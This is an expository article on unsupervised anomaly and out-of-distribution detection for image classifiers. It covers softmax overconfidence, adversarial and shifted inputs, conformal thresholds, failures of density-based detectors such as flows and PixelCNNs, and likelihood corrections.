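# Unsupervised anomaly detection for flagging adversarial or out-of-distribution inputs to a classifier

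## What is an anomaly detector for a classifier meant to catch?

An anomaly detector runs alongside a classifier and flags inputs that look unlike normal data. The classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. A neural network might label photographs "cat" or "dog", and it returns one of those labels even for a photograph of furniture, so the detector determines whether the label is used.

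What happens to a flagged input depends on the application. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou et al., 2021) gives the examples of a food classifier, which should reject users' selfies, and a self-driving car, which should hand control to the driver when it meets a scene unlike any in its training. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini et al., 2021) suggests that the system could also switch to a fail-safe policy while a person looks at the input. It adds that such detectors need a low false-alarm rate, because operators who receive too many false alarms start to ignore them.

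### Why a classifier answers confidently on any input

Engineers train a classifier on labelled examples, which statisticians treat as random draws from a probability distribution, the training distribution. Most training assumes that the inputs the classifier receives in use come from this same distribution, which Yang and colleagues call the closed-world assumption. Inputs from the training distribution are called in-distribution, and inputs from any other distribution are called out-of-distribution (OOD). Good results on the training distribution are no reason to expect the classifier to give sensible answers to OOD inputs.

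The answer still comes with a number that looks like confidence. The network's last layer computes a raw score for each class, here z_cat and z_dog, and a function called softmax turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. With two classes,

P(cat) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_cat − z_dog))).

The classifier's probabilities depend only on the gap between the two raw scores, and it assigns no probability to "neither". If z_cat is 5 higher than the other score for a photograph of an airplane, the classifier reports a cat with 99.3% probability.

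Far from the training data, the gap between a classifier's highest raw score and the others is usually large. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed this for networks of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear. When every number in an input is multiplied by a growing factor t, the network eventually acts as a single linear function plus a constant, so each raw score follows a straight line in t. Unless the top lines have equal slopes, the gap between them grows without limit and the top probability tends to 1. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes adding an extra class whose probability overtakes those of the real classes far from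 the data.

The theorem means we cannot assume in general that a classifier's confidence falls as inputs get farther from the training data. It does not prove that an airplane gets a confident label, because pixel values have a maximum and no one can scale a photograph up indefinitely. A low top probability still carries some information, and Hendrycks and Gimpel's maximum-softmax baseline uses the top probability as an anomaly score.

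### Four photographs

Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier receives four photographs: an ordinary cat, an airplane, a cat photograph that an attacker has altered, and an unaltered photograph of a cat in an odd pose.

The ordinary cat is in-distribution and the classifier labels it correctly. The detector should let it pass.

The airplane is OOD because it introduces a class for which the classifier has no label, a change known as semantic shift. Any answer the classifier gives is wrong, so the detector should flag the input. The airplane is a far OOD input because it does not resemble the training data; a fox would be a near one. Similarity in meaning does not always match similarity in pixels. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* that a dog with cat-like fur can be closer in pixels to a given cat than cats of other breeds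 are.

Covariate shift is a change in an input's appearance that leaves its correct label the same, such as a change caused by dim light or a new camera. It is less clear whether a detector should flag these inputs. According to *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used benchmark, an ideal system keeps classifying them correctly and flags only semantic shift. But the classifier may fail long before the correct label becomes doubtful. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues brightened in steps the test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the original images to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. They ask at which step the images became OOD, which the definition does not specify.

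The altered cat photograph is an adversarial input. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual formal definition, in which the attacker starts from a photograph x and looks for an x′ that differs from x by less than a small amount ε but receives a different label. A person still sees a cat, but the classifier reports a dog, often with high confidence, and the detector should flag the photograph. An attacker who knows about the detector can try to fool it too. This is called an adaptive attack.

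A classifier may label a photo of a cat in an odd pose "dog" even though nobody has tampered with the photo, cats are a known class, and the photo came from the same source as the training data. Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag hard natural inputs like this one.

Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor exists to stop wrong predictions before they do damage, so a perfect one would flag exactly the inputs that the classifier mislabels. On this view, OOD detection is only a proxy for the real task, because it rejects unfamiliar inputs that the classifier handles well and passes familiar ones that the classifier gets wrong. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues object that many researchers say they want to detect a classifier's failures but then score their detectors on whether an input came from another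 dataset. Such a test counts the misclassified odd-pose cat as normal and rewards the detector for letting it through. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) makes the same objection.

Yang and colleagues instead say OOD detection concerns inputs to which the model cannot, or should not, generalise. An image classifier should generalise to cats in every pose, so the remedy for the odd-pose cat is a better classifier. They make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a model may have to refuse anything that departs from its training data. The error-based target also has a practical problem, because it can change whenever the classifier is retrained. If the new classifier labels the odd-pose cat correctly, flagging that image becomes a mistake. Jaeger and colleagues recognise this problem, so they want researchers to judge the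 detector and the classifier together.

The dispute is partly about goals and partly about what a detector can measure. Many detectors use the classifier's internal activations. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), these detectors test whether an input produces atypical activations, which is different from testing whether it came from another distribution or whether the classifier labeled it incorrectly. The odd-pose cat may produce strange activations, but it may also produce ordinary dog activations, in which case such a detector has no basis for flagging it.

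*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses two scores, one for whether the input is in-distribution and one for whether the label is trustworthy. Each score has its own threshold, and the system accepts an answer only if the input clears both. The system can therefore reject the odd-pose cat for its untrustworthy label without calling it OOD. This leaves open whether a single score could catch both that cat and the attacker's.

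### What "unsupervised" means

An unsupervised detector learns only from normal data, though it may use that data's class labels. In *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) fit their detector on labelled natural images but call it unsupervised because they use no adversarial or OOD inputs to fit or tune it. Some older work calls training on purely normal examples "semi-supervised", as Ruff and colleagues note. They also warn that data treated as normal often contains a few unnoticed anomalies, which distort the boundary that the detector learns.

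The main alternative is a detector trained on known attacks. Engineers run several attack algorithms against the classifier, then train a second classifier to tell the altered images from clean ones. It can do well on the attacks in its training set, but Raghuram and colleagues observe that such detectors often generalise poorly to other attacks. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues note that malicious users in general look for new strategies because familiar ones are the easiest to block. Accidental anomalies pose a similar problem, because anything that is not normal counts as an anomaly and no collection of examples can represent every kind.

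Training on sample outliers falls between these approaches. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) further trained a classifier to spread its probability evenly over the classes when given images from a large, miscellaneous collection. They then tested it on other sorts of outliers. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the outliers, a CIFAR-10 classifier's false alarm rate on normal images fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. The training also helped detect some anomalies quite different from the sample outliers. For example, a classifier of house-number digits could detect emojis after exposure to natural images.

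These results suggest that example anomalies can help, but the choice of examples matters a good deal. When the same researchers used images distorted with noise as their outliers, the network memorised the noise pattern and detected new anomalies no better than before. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) identifies two more conditions under which sample outliers fall short: very diverse normal data and very subtle anomalies.

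The unsupervised approach therefore suits a designer who cannot say in advance what the anomalies will be, but it still relies on assumptions. Ruff and colleagues explain that several classic methods implicitly treat anomalies as equally likely anywhere in the space of possible inputs. The altered cat fits that assumption badly, because the attacker deliberately placed it next to a real one in that space.

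### Scores, thresholds and metrics

A detector gives each input an anomaly score, which is higher for more unusual inputs. The operator picks a threshold, and the system flags every input that scores above it. The detection rate is the share of anomalous inputs that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate, so neither means much without the other.

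The AUROC is the most common measure of a detector's performance that does not depend on a single threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate as the threshold varies, and it equals the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The other standard figure, FPR@95, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. Lower is better. FPR stands for "false positive rate", but papers use "false positive" in two opposite senses. Liang, Li and Srikant, in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), call in-distribution inputs positive, so their false positive is an OOD input, such as an airplane, that the detector accepts. *In or Out?* (2023) also counts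 falsely accepted OOD inputs. In the Outlier Exposure paper, Hendrycks and colleagues call OOD inputs positive, so their false positive is an in-distribution input, such as an ordinary cat, that the detector flags. Their FPR at 95% is therefore the share of in-distribution inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical-imaging benchmarks, mixes the conventions by calling OOD inputs positive but setting the threshold so that the detector correctly classes 95% of in-distribution inputs.

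The two versions of FPR@95 can differ widely for the same detector. Suppose a detector separates 90% of OOD inputs perfectly from normal inputs and gives the other 10% scores distributed exactly like those of normal inputs. A threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs also accepts 95% of that 10%, so FPR@95 in the sense of Liang and colleagues is 9.5%. To detect 95% of OOD inputs, the threshold must be low enough to flag half of that 10%, which also flags half of all normal inputs, so FPR@95 in the Outlier Exposure sense is 50%. The AUROC is 0.95 under either convention.

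### Setting the threshold from normal data

An operator without example anomalies can still control the false-alarm rate, since that rate depends on normal inputs alone. The method is to set aside some normal inputs that played no part in fitting the detector, score them, and compare each new input with them. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse a precise version. With n held-out scores, called calibration scores, a new input gets the conformal p-value

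p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1).

Suppose 9 of 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the new input's score. The p-value is then (1 + 9) / (999 + 1) = 0.01. An operator who will tolerate false alarms on 1% of normal inputs flags every input with a p-value of 0.01 or less.

If the new input is normal and there are no ties, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when ranked with the 999 calibration scores. Its p-value is 0.01 or less only when its score ranks in the top ten, which happens with probability 10/1,000. Ties can only lower this probability. The argument does not depend on how the detector computes its scores, and it does not require a formula for the distribution of normal data.

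The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration scores together with the scores of new normal inputs would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) requires it only of calibration samples and normal test samples, and allows outliers to come from any distributions, so an attacker's photograph does not break the guarantee. A new camera might break it by raising the detector's scores for ordinary cat photographs, because the calibration scores would no longer represent the normal inputs that arrive. Reusing the detector's training data for calibration also breaks it, since a detector tends to give lower scores to the inputs it was fitted on.

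The 1% is also an average over possible calibration sets, so the actual rate for an operator's single set may differ. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) measured this variation by splitting about 530,000 spare images of house numbers into 53 calibration sets of 10,000. They set a nominal false-alarm rate of 10% with each set and measured the actual rate on the remaining images. The rates followed a beta distribution around 10%, as theory predicts. For 999 calibration scores and a nominal rate of 1%, the same theory predicts an actual rate between roughly 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of calibration sets. Bates and colleagues also construct stricter p-values that hold for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, though using them loses some detections.

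This bound doesn't guarantee that the detector catches anomalies. A detector that assigned scores at random would also satisfy it, flagging 1% of ordinary cats and 1% of airplanes.

### When anomalies are rare

Even a detector with good detection and false-alarm rates can be wrong about most of the inputs it flags. If 1,000 of 1,000,000 inputs are anomalous, a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate flags 950 of the anomalies and 49,950 of the 999,000 normal inputs. About 2% of its 50,900 flags are correct.

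Anomalies are usually more common in benchmarks. The Outlier Exposure experiments used one OOD input for every five normal ones, and at that ratio the same detection and false-alarm rates would make 79% of flags correct. AUROC would be the same in both cases because it does not depend on how common anomalies are. To make half of the flags correct in the million-input example, the operator would have to lower the false-alarm rate below 0.1% while still detecting 95% of the anomalies.

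Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard rule for running many tests at once, keeps the expected share of wrong flags below a chosen level when it uses conformal p-values. The rule sorts the p-values of m inputs, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most k/m times the chosen level, and flags those k inputs. When anomalies are rare, the rule needs many calibration scores. With 999 of them, no p-value can be lower than 0.001, and for a target of 10% wrong flags among a million inputs, at least 10,000 inputs would have to reach that minimum. Only about 2,000 would, even if all of the roughly 1,000 anomalies did, so the rule would almost certainly flag nothing. Even if the detector ranked every anomaly above every calibration score, it would need about 9,000 calibration scores before the rule began to flag the anomalies.

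All these calculations count hard natural inputs as normal. If the classifier mislabels 2% of the 999,000 normal inputs, it makes 19,980 errors on them, about twenty times the number of anomalies. Flagging any of those errors counts as a false alarm, even though it would help an operator who wanted to stop wrong answers.

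## How does a density-based detector work, and why can it misjudge inputs?

A density-based detector fits a model to the training inputs and flags any new input to which the model assigns a low probability density. Bishop proposed this check for neural networks in the 1990s, and deep generative models later made it possible to apply it to photographs with thousands of pixel values. The model needs no labels, and the detector does not use the classifier. It would score the photograph of the cat in an odd pose by how unusual the photograph is, whether or not the classifier mislabels it.

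The probability that an input falls in some region is the density integrated over that region. Unlike a probability, a density can therefore exceed 1, and its value depends on the units of measurement. If the density of people's heights is 2 at some height when measured in metres, it is 0.02 at that height in centimetres.

### How a model learns the density of images

Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the average log-density of the training inputs as high as possible. This is the same as minimising the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the mismatch between the true distribution p* and the model p:

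KL(p* ‖ p) = −E[log p(x)] − H(p*).

Here E is the average over inputs drawn from p*. H(p*) is the entropy, which measures how spread out the true distribution is and does not depend on the model. Because a density must integrate to 1, raising it in one place lowers it somewhere else. The detector relies on unfamiliar inputs ending up with low density, but training never tests this because only normal inputs enter the average.

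Autoregressive models build the density one number at a time. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and the model factors its probability as

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

PixelCNN, a network of this type, goes through the image row by row and predicts each value from the earlier ones. The log-density of the image is the sum of the log-probabilities of its 3,072 values.

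A normalizing flow is an invertible function f that turns an image x into an equally long list of numbers z = f(x), called the latent representation. Training shapes f so that the latents of training images look like draws from a standard normal distribution. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of the image:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(∂f/∂x)|.

The first term is the log-density of the latent under a normal distribution. In the second term, the Jacobian ∂f/∂x is the matrix of derivatives of each latent number with respect to each pixel value. Its determinant measures how much f stretches volume around x. For example, if f doubles a single number, the determinant is 2 and the density of x is twice that of z, because f⁻¹ squeezes the same probability into half the space.

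Diffusion models learn from noise. Engineers add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to a training image and train a network D to recover the original. The denoiser with the smallest mean squared error satisfies

D(x_σ) = x_σ + σ² ∇ log p(x_σ),

where x_σ is the noisy image and p(x_σ) is the density of noisy images. The denoiser's correction therefore points in the direction in which the log-density rises fastest. The usual training loss yields only a lower bound on log p(x), but solving a differential equation that carries the image gradually to pure noise gives log p(x) itself, up to numerical error.

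Researchers often report densities in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower value means a higher density.

### PixelDefend and adversarial images

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (*PixelDefend*, 2017) used a density model to detect adversarial images. They hypothesised that such images lie where the training distribution has low probability, so the classifier was trained on few examples like them. They trained a PixelCNN on clean CIFAR-10 photographs, then used it to score images altered by four attacks on a classifier with 92% accuracy and, for comparison, by random noise. The alterations changed pixel values by at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels, which people can barely see. Although the PixelCNN was trained without information about the attacks or the classifier, it typically gave adversarial images densities several orders of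 magnitude lower than clean ones.

Song and colleagues turned the density into a test by ranking each new image's density among those of the training images and computing a p-value of the same form as the conformal one. Because they reused the training images for calibration, the conformal guarantee no longer holds, but the p-values of clean test images were still almost uniform, as they should be. The test worked best on attacks that make larger changes. The signal was weaker but still clear for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, which search for the smallest change that fools the classifier.

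Random noise also lowered the density, although it reduced the classifier's accuracy much less. This suggests that the PixelCNN was assigning lower density to irregular pixels in general. Even a small effect adds up: if noise lowers the log-probability of each of the 3,072 predictions by a tenth of a bit on average, the total falls by about 307 bits, which divides the image's density by about 2³⁰⁷.

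The same model could also repair images. PixelDefend moves through the image and replaces each value with the most probable one within a small distance of the original, then passes the result to the classifier. Against the strongest attack tested on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy from 32% to 70%. The attacks tested did not account for the repair step. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports an attack that did, which cut accuracy to 9%.

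### Models that prefer the wrong images

A year after PixelDefend, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested density models on OOD images in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, and then scored photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers averaged 2.389. Fewer bits mean higher likelihood, so the model assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers, by about 3,300 bits per image, even though the training data contained nothing like them. Histograms showed that the entire house-number distribution had shifted, so the difference in averages was not due to a few outliers.

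The failure recurred with other data. A Glow model trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, gave higher density to the handwritten digits of MNIST than to its own training data. Models trained on celebrity faces (CelebA) or on ImageNet, a large, varied photograph collection, also gave higher density to house numbers. PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders, another type of generative model, failed in the same way. The failure did not occur in reverse, as a Glow model trained on house numbers correctly gave lower density to CIFAR-10 images.

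Nalisnick and colleagues then separated the two terms of the change-of-variables formula. The latent term, log p(z), was slightly lower for house numbers than for CIFAR-10 images, which is the desired order, but the volume term was much higher for house numbers and outweighed the latent term. To test whether the volume term caused the wrong ranking, they trained flows that stretch volume equally for every input, so that this term could not affect the ranking. These flows also assigned higher likelihood to house numbers. They could explain the gap in these simpler flows using the means and variances of the two datasets and the curvature of the model's log-density.

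### Local pixels and simple images

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked inside flows for the cause. Glow and similar flows consist of coupling layers. Each layer leaves some of the pixels alone and uses them to compute a shift t and a scale s for the rest:

new value = (old value + t) · exp(s).

The volume term is the sum of the scales s, so training favors large scales. But large scales also magnify the latent numbers, which lowers their density under the normal distribution. The layer can avoid this if t first brings the old value close to zero, which requires −t to predict the pixel accurately. An image therefore receives high density whenever the layers can predict its hidden pixels from its visible ones.

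Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, so a flow can predict pixels well without representing what the photograph shows. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a flow trained on clothing accurately predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits. The flow's scales were largest in patches of uniform colour, where prediction is easiest, so a photograph of an airplane against a clear sky could receive a higher density than most photographs of cats.

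They also found a subtler mechanism by hiding the top or bottom half of the image from alternate layers, so that neighbouring pixels could not reveal the hidden half of a digit. The first layer predicted the hidden half badly, but later layers reconstructed it almost perfectly because earlier layers had encoded information about it in the visible half. This mechanism also works on any image.

Kirichenko and colleagues showed that a flow can learn to give one dataset high density and another low density when explicitly trained to do so. They also found that narrowing the networks that compute s and t helped flows trained on clothing detect digits. They conclude that the architecture affects OOD detection more than the training objective does, because many distributions fit the training data equally well but put the remaining probability in different places.

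Coupling layers cannot be the whole explanation, because PixelCNNs have none and fail too. A more general account starts from entropy. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, build on an identity that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem applied to this problem. For normal data P, OOD data Q and a model p,

E_P[log p] − E_Q[log p] = KL(Q ‖ p) − KL(P ‖ p) + H(Q) − H(P).

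The left side should be positive for density to separate the two. When the OOD images are much simpler than the normal ones, H(Q) − H(P) is very negative and can outweigh the mismatch KL(Q ‖ p), even if the model fits P perfectly.

Kim and Yoon tested this by adding Gaussian noise to images of house numbers before scoring them with Glow. Noise with a standard deviation of about 1% of the pixel range was enough to bring the AUROC close to 1. The numbers were still just as easy for a person to read, but the images had lost the smoothness that made them easy to predict. This fits the PixelDefend results, where faint irregularities also lowered the density. A pixel-density detector can therefore flag an image of a cat because of slight noise, yet miss a clean image of a house number.

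### Where the density is highest, there may be no data

Better architectures and more data would not remove every difficulty, because even when the model is exact, the point of highest density in high dimensions can be very unlike a typical sample.

A CIFAR-10 flow uses a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions for its latents. The log-density at a point x is a constant minus ‖x‖²/2, where ‖x‖ is the distance from the origin, so the density is highest at the origin. A sample's squared distance is a sum of 3,072 squared standard normal numbers, each averaging 1, so samples lie about √3072 ≈ 55 from the origin, nearly all within 2 or 3 units of that. Their log-density is about 3072/2 = 1,536 lower than at the origin. Practically no samples fall near the origin because the volume there is tiny, as the volume of a thin shell at radius r grows as r³⁰⁷¹.

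A detector that flags low density would accept the origin as the most normal point. A typicality test would reject the origin because it flags any input whose log-density is far above or below the average for normal data. The log-densities of samples in this example have a standard deviation of about 39, and the origin's log-density is about 39 standard deviations above the average.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* points out that typicality depends on which property of the input the test measures. Suppose the test used the average of the 3,072 coordinates, which is close to 0 for samples from the same distribution. The origin would then look typical, while the point whose coordinates are all 1 would look extremely strange, even though its distance from the origin is exactly √3072. Log-density is one reasonable property to test, but the normal data give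 no reason to choose it over others.

### Density changes with the coordinates

In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) raise the more basic objection that density depends on how data is represented. Whether a photograph is anomalous should not depend on how a computer stores it. They propose as a principle that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, a detector should flag the same inputs after any continuous, invertible change of representation. Density-based detection can violate this principle because a transformation lowers density where it spreads points apart and raises it where it pushes them together.

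Le Lan and Dinh's simplest example applies a distribution's own cumulative distribution function to the data. Suppose x follows N(0,1), the standard normal distribution, and u is the probability of drawing a number below x. Then u is uniform between 0 and 1. The central value x = 0 becomes u = 0.5 and the extreme value x = 4 becomes u = 0.99997, and both now have density 1. No information has been lost, but density can no longer rank the two points. A typicality test can't distinguish them either, because every point has exactly the average log-density. Le Lan and Dinh extend the construction to many dimensions and show that a suitable transformation can impose almost any density ranking, even if it changes only one coordinate. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) also gives an analytic example where a search for low-density events fails after a change of variables.

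Pixel values are themselves the result of such a transformation, because ordinary image files store roughly the light intensity raised to the power 1/2.2. Converting the values back to intensities divides the density by 2.2v^1.2 for each pixel value v, on a scale from 0 to 1. If every value in one image is twice as high as in another, the conversion raises the darker image's log density relative to the brighter one's by 1.2 bits per dimension, more than the 1.075 bits that separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs. A routine change of file format could therefore reverse a ranking based on a gap of that size.

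Le Lan and Dinh conclude that a density detector relies on an assumption hidden in the choice of representation. They argue that designers should state this assumption openly, but they do not conclude that density is useless.

### The best test compares two distributions

Density also answers a different question from the one a detector poses. A low p(x) means that x is rare among normal inputs. To decide whether x is an anomaly, we also need to know how common it is among anomalies. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, says that ranking inputs by the ratio

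r(x) = p(x | anomaly) / p(x | normal)

gives the highest possible detection rate at every false-alarm rate. The ratio does not depend on the coordinates, because a change of variables multiplies both densities by the same factor.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* uses a one-dimensional example in which normal data follow N(0,1) and anomalies follow N(2,1), a normal distribution centred on 2. The ratio works out as

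r(x) = exp(−(x − 2)²/2 + x²/2) = exp(2x − 2).

A density detector treats x = −3 and x = 3 alike because they are equally improbable under the normal data. But the ratio of anomalous to normal density is exp(4) ≈ 55 at x = 3 and exp(−8) ≈ 0.0003 at x = −3. If normal and anomalous inputs were equally common, the input at 3 would be an anomaly with 98% probability. The input at −3 would be an anomaly with only 0.03% probability, so it is almost certainly normal even though it is rare.

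The ratio achieves an AUROC of 0.921 here, and the exact density of the normal data achieves 0.855. A model that describes the normal data very badly can still be a better detector than the exact density. For example, if the model is N(μ,1) with its centre μ moved far to the left, its density falls steadily as x increases, so it ranks inputs exactly as the ratio does and also achieves 0.921.

The improvement depends on knowing that the anomalies lie to the right. If they were centred on −2, the shifted model would score 0.079, while the exact density would still score 0.855. A designer who doesn't know where anomalies will appear therefore has some reason to choose the exact density, even though it scores lower than the shifted model when they lie to the right.

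Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) make this reason precise in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. If anomalies are uniformly distributed over the region where normal data can occur, p(x | anomaly) is constant there, so the ratio p(x | anomaly) / p(x | normal) depends only on p(x | normal). Ranking inputs by low density is then the same as ranking them by the ratio, so density gives the best possible AUROC. Bishop had already shown that thresholding the density is the right decision rule under this assumption.

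The assumption that anomalies are spread uniformly is a strong one for photographs. An image drawn uniformly from all possible pixel values looks like television static, which density models do reject, but house numbers and airplanes occupy a tiny, highly structured part of pixel space. Uniformity also depends on the coordinates, since anomalies spread evenly over pixel values would not be spread evenly over light intensities. Järve and colleagues conjecture that some transformation always makes the anomalies uniform, but finding it seems to require knowing how the anomalies are distributed.

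### Do better generative models detect more?

If density were the right score and detectors failed only because their models estimated it poorly, better models should detect more anomalous inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports three tests of this prediction.

In one experiment, researchers fitted a Gaussian to each class using the internal features of an ImageNet classifier, with a shared covariance matrix estimated from the data. They then degraded this density model by moving the matrix step by step towards the identity matrix. With each step, the model fit normal data less well, but its AUROC improved for detecting ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside the training set.

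Another test used flows of different sizes, trained on celebrity faces, to detect CIFAR-10 images. The flows that fitted the faces worst were poor detectors, but beyond a certain point, better fit went with lower AUROC.

The remaining test used a Diffusion Transformer, a much stronger image generator trained on ImageNet, with its denoising loss as the anomaly score. The score worked reasonably well on wildlife photographs from the iNaturalist collection but failed badly on close-up photographs of textures. The model could often reconstruct noisy texture images accurately, although it had not trained on them. Low-level regularities seem to carry over to unfamiliar images in diffusion models, much as in flows.

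The paper adds that a detailed model may capture distinctions that are irrelevant to the user. For example, a training set might contain equal numbers of dog and cat photographs, with the dogs split evenly among 1,000 breeds and the cats among 10. Each dog breed is then 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model that tracks breeds will rate most dogs as more anomalous than cats. If the detector is meant to catch airplanes, tracking breeds only makes it worse.

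Järve and colleagues obtained partly contrary results when they fitted several density models to the features of CIFAR-10 classifiers and measured how well each detected near OOD images. A diffusion model scored 0.873, against 0.692 for a single Gaussian, 0.629 for a mixture of Gaussians and 0.596 for kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of density on every training point. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the single Gaussian did better, scoring 0.709 against 0.522 for the diffusion model. They suspect their diffusion model was too small for 200 classes. Together, the experiments indicate that a very crude model can be a poor detector, but improving the fit to normal data does not reliably improve detection.

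### Corrections to the likelihood

Researchers have proposed several ways to correct the density score, and each adds an assumption about how anomalies differ from normal data.

Likelihood-ratio methods train a second model to represent what images have in common, such as smooth backgrounds, and subtract its log-density from that of the main model. Ren and colleagues introduced this approach because they believed background pixels dominate the likelihood. The resulting ratio approximates the ideal one only if the background model's distribution happens to resemble that of the anomalies.

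Serrà and colleagues proposed complexity corrections, which use an ordinary image compressor such as PNG in place of the second model. They compare the number of bits the density model assigns to an image with the size of the compressed file, so simplicity alone no longer makes an image look normal. The correction relies on the assumption that file size captures whatever inflates the density.

Typicality tests assume that anomalies have unusual log-densities, whether high or low. Kirichenko and colleagues note that such a test cannot detect OOD images if their log-densities have the same range as those of normal images. The original version averaged over a batch of inputs, which makes small shifts easier to detect but requires batches that are entirely normal or entirely OOD. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan,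 2026) also tests whole batches. A system that must judge one photograph at a time cannot use these batch tests directly.

Kim and Yoon compared these corrections on ten pairs of datasets, using the same type of flow throughout. The table gives the AUROC for four of the pairs, with the normal data named first.

| Score | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | SVHN / CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 / CelebA | MNIST / FashionMNIST |
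|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density alone | 0.026 | 0.997 | 0.635 | 0.979 |
| Complexity correction | 0.794 | 0.991 | 0.625 | 0.341 |
| Typicality of log-density | 0.887 | 0.994 | 0.363 | 0.969 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.851 | 0.964 | 0.702 | 0.087 |
| SPEM | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.983 | 1.000 |
| Feature similarity alone | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.000 |

All three corrections help greatly on the well-known failure with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and house numbers as the OOD data, but each does worse than plain density on some other pair of datasets. With digits as the normal data and clothing as the OOD data, density alone works well, but the complexity correction and the likelihood ratio rank most clothing as more normal than the digits. An operator who does not know what the anomalies will look like cannot tell in advance which correction to use.

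SPEM, Kim and Yoon's own method, compares a new image with the training images in the feature space of a network trained on ImageNet. The less similar the image is to its nearest match, the more noise SPEM adds to it before computing the flow's density. This gave an AUROC above 0.92 on all ten pairs. We should be careful in crediting the flow, because the similarity score by itself did as well or better on nine of the ten (last row of the table). A variant that discarded the image and gave the flow only the noise also performed about as well as the full method. Kim and Yoon do not claim to beat similarity alone on these pairs. When they deliberately weakened the similarity signal in a simulation, adding the density raised the AUROC from about 0.76 to between 0.78 and 0.82.

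### Statistics from the path of a diffusion model

A detector that uses a diffusion model can measure more than a single density. DDPM-OOD adds several levels of noise to an image, has the model remove it, and compares the reconstructions with the original. LMD masks parts of the image and checks how well the model fills them in. DiffPath measures how fast the path from image to noise changes and how sharply it bends.

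*EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures the denoiser's uncertainty. Many clean images could have produced a given noisy one, and the covariance matrix of those candidates equals the noise variance σ² times the Jacobian of the ideal denoiser. EigenScore estimates the largest eigenvalues of this matrix, which give the variance in the directions where the candidates differ most, and adds them up over several noise levels. To estimate them, it changes the noisy image slightly and measures how much the denoiser's output changes.

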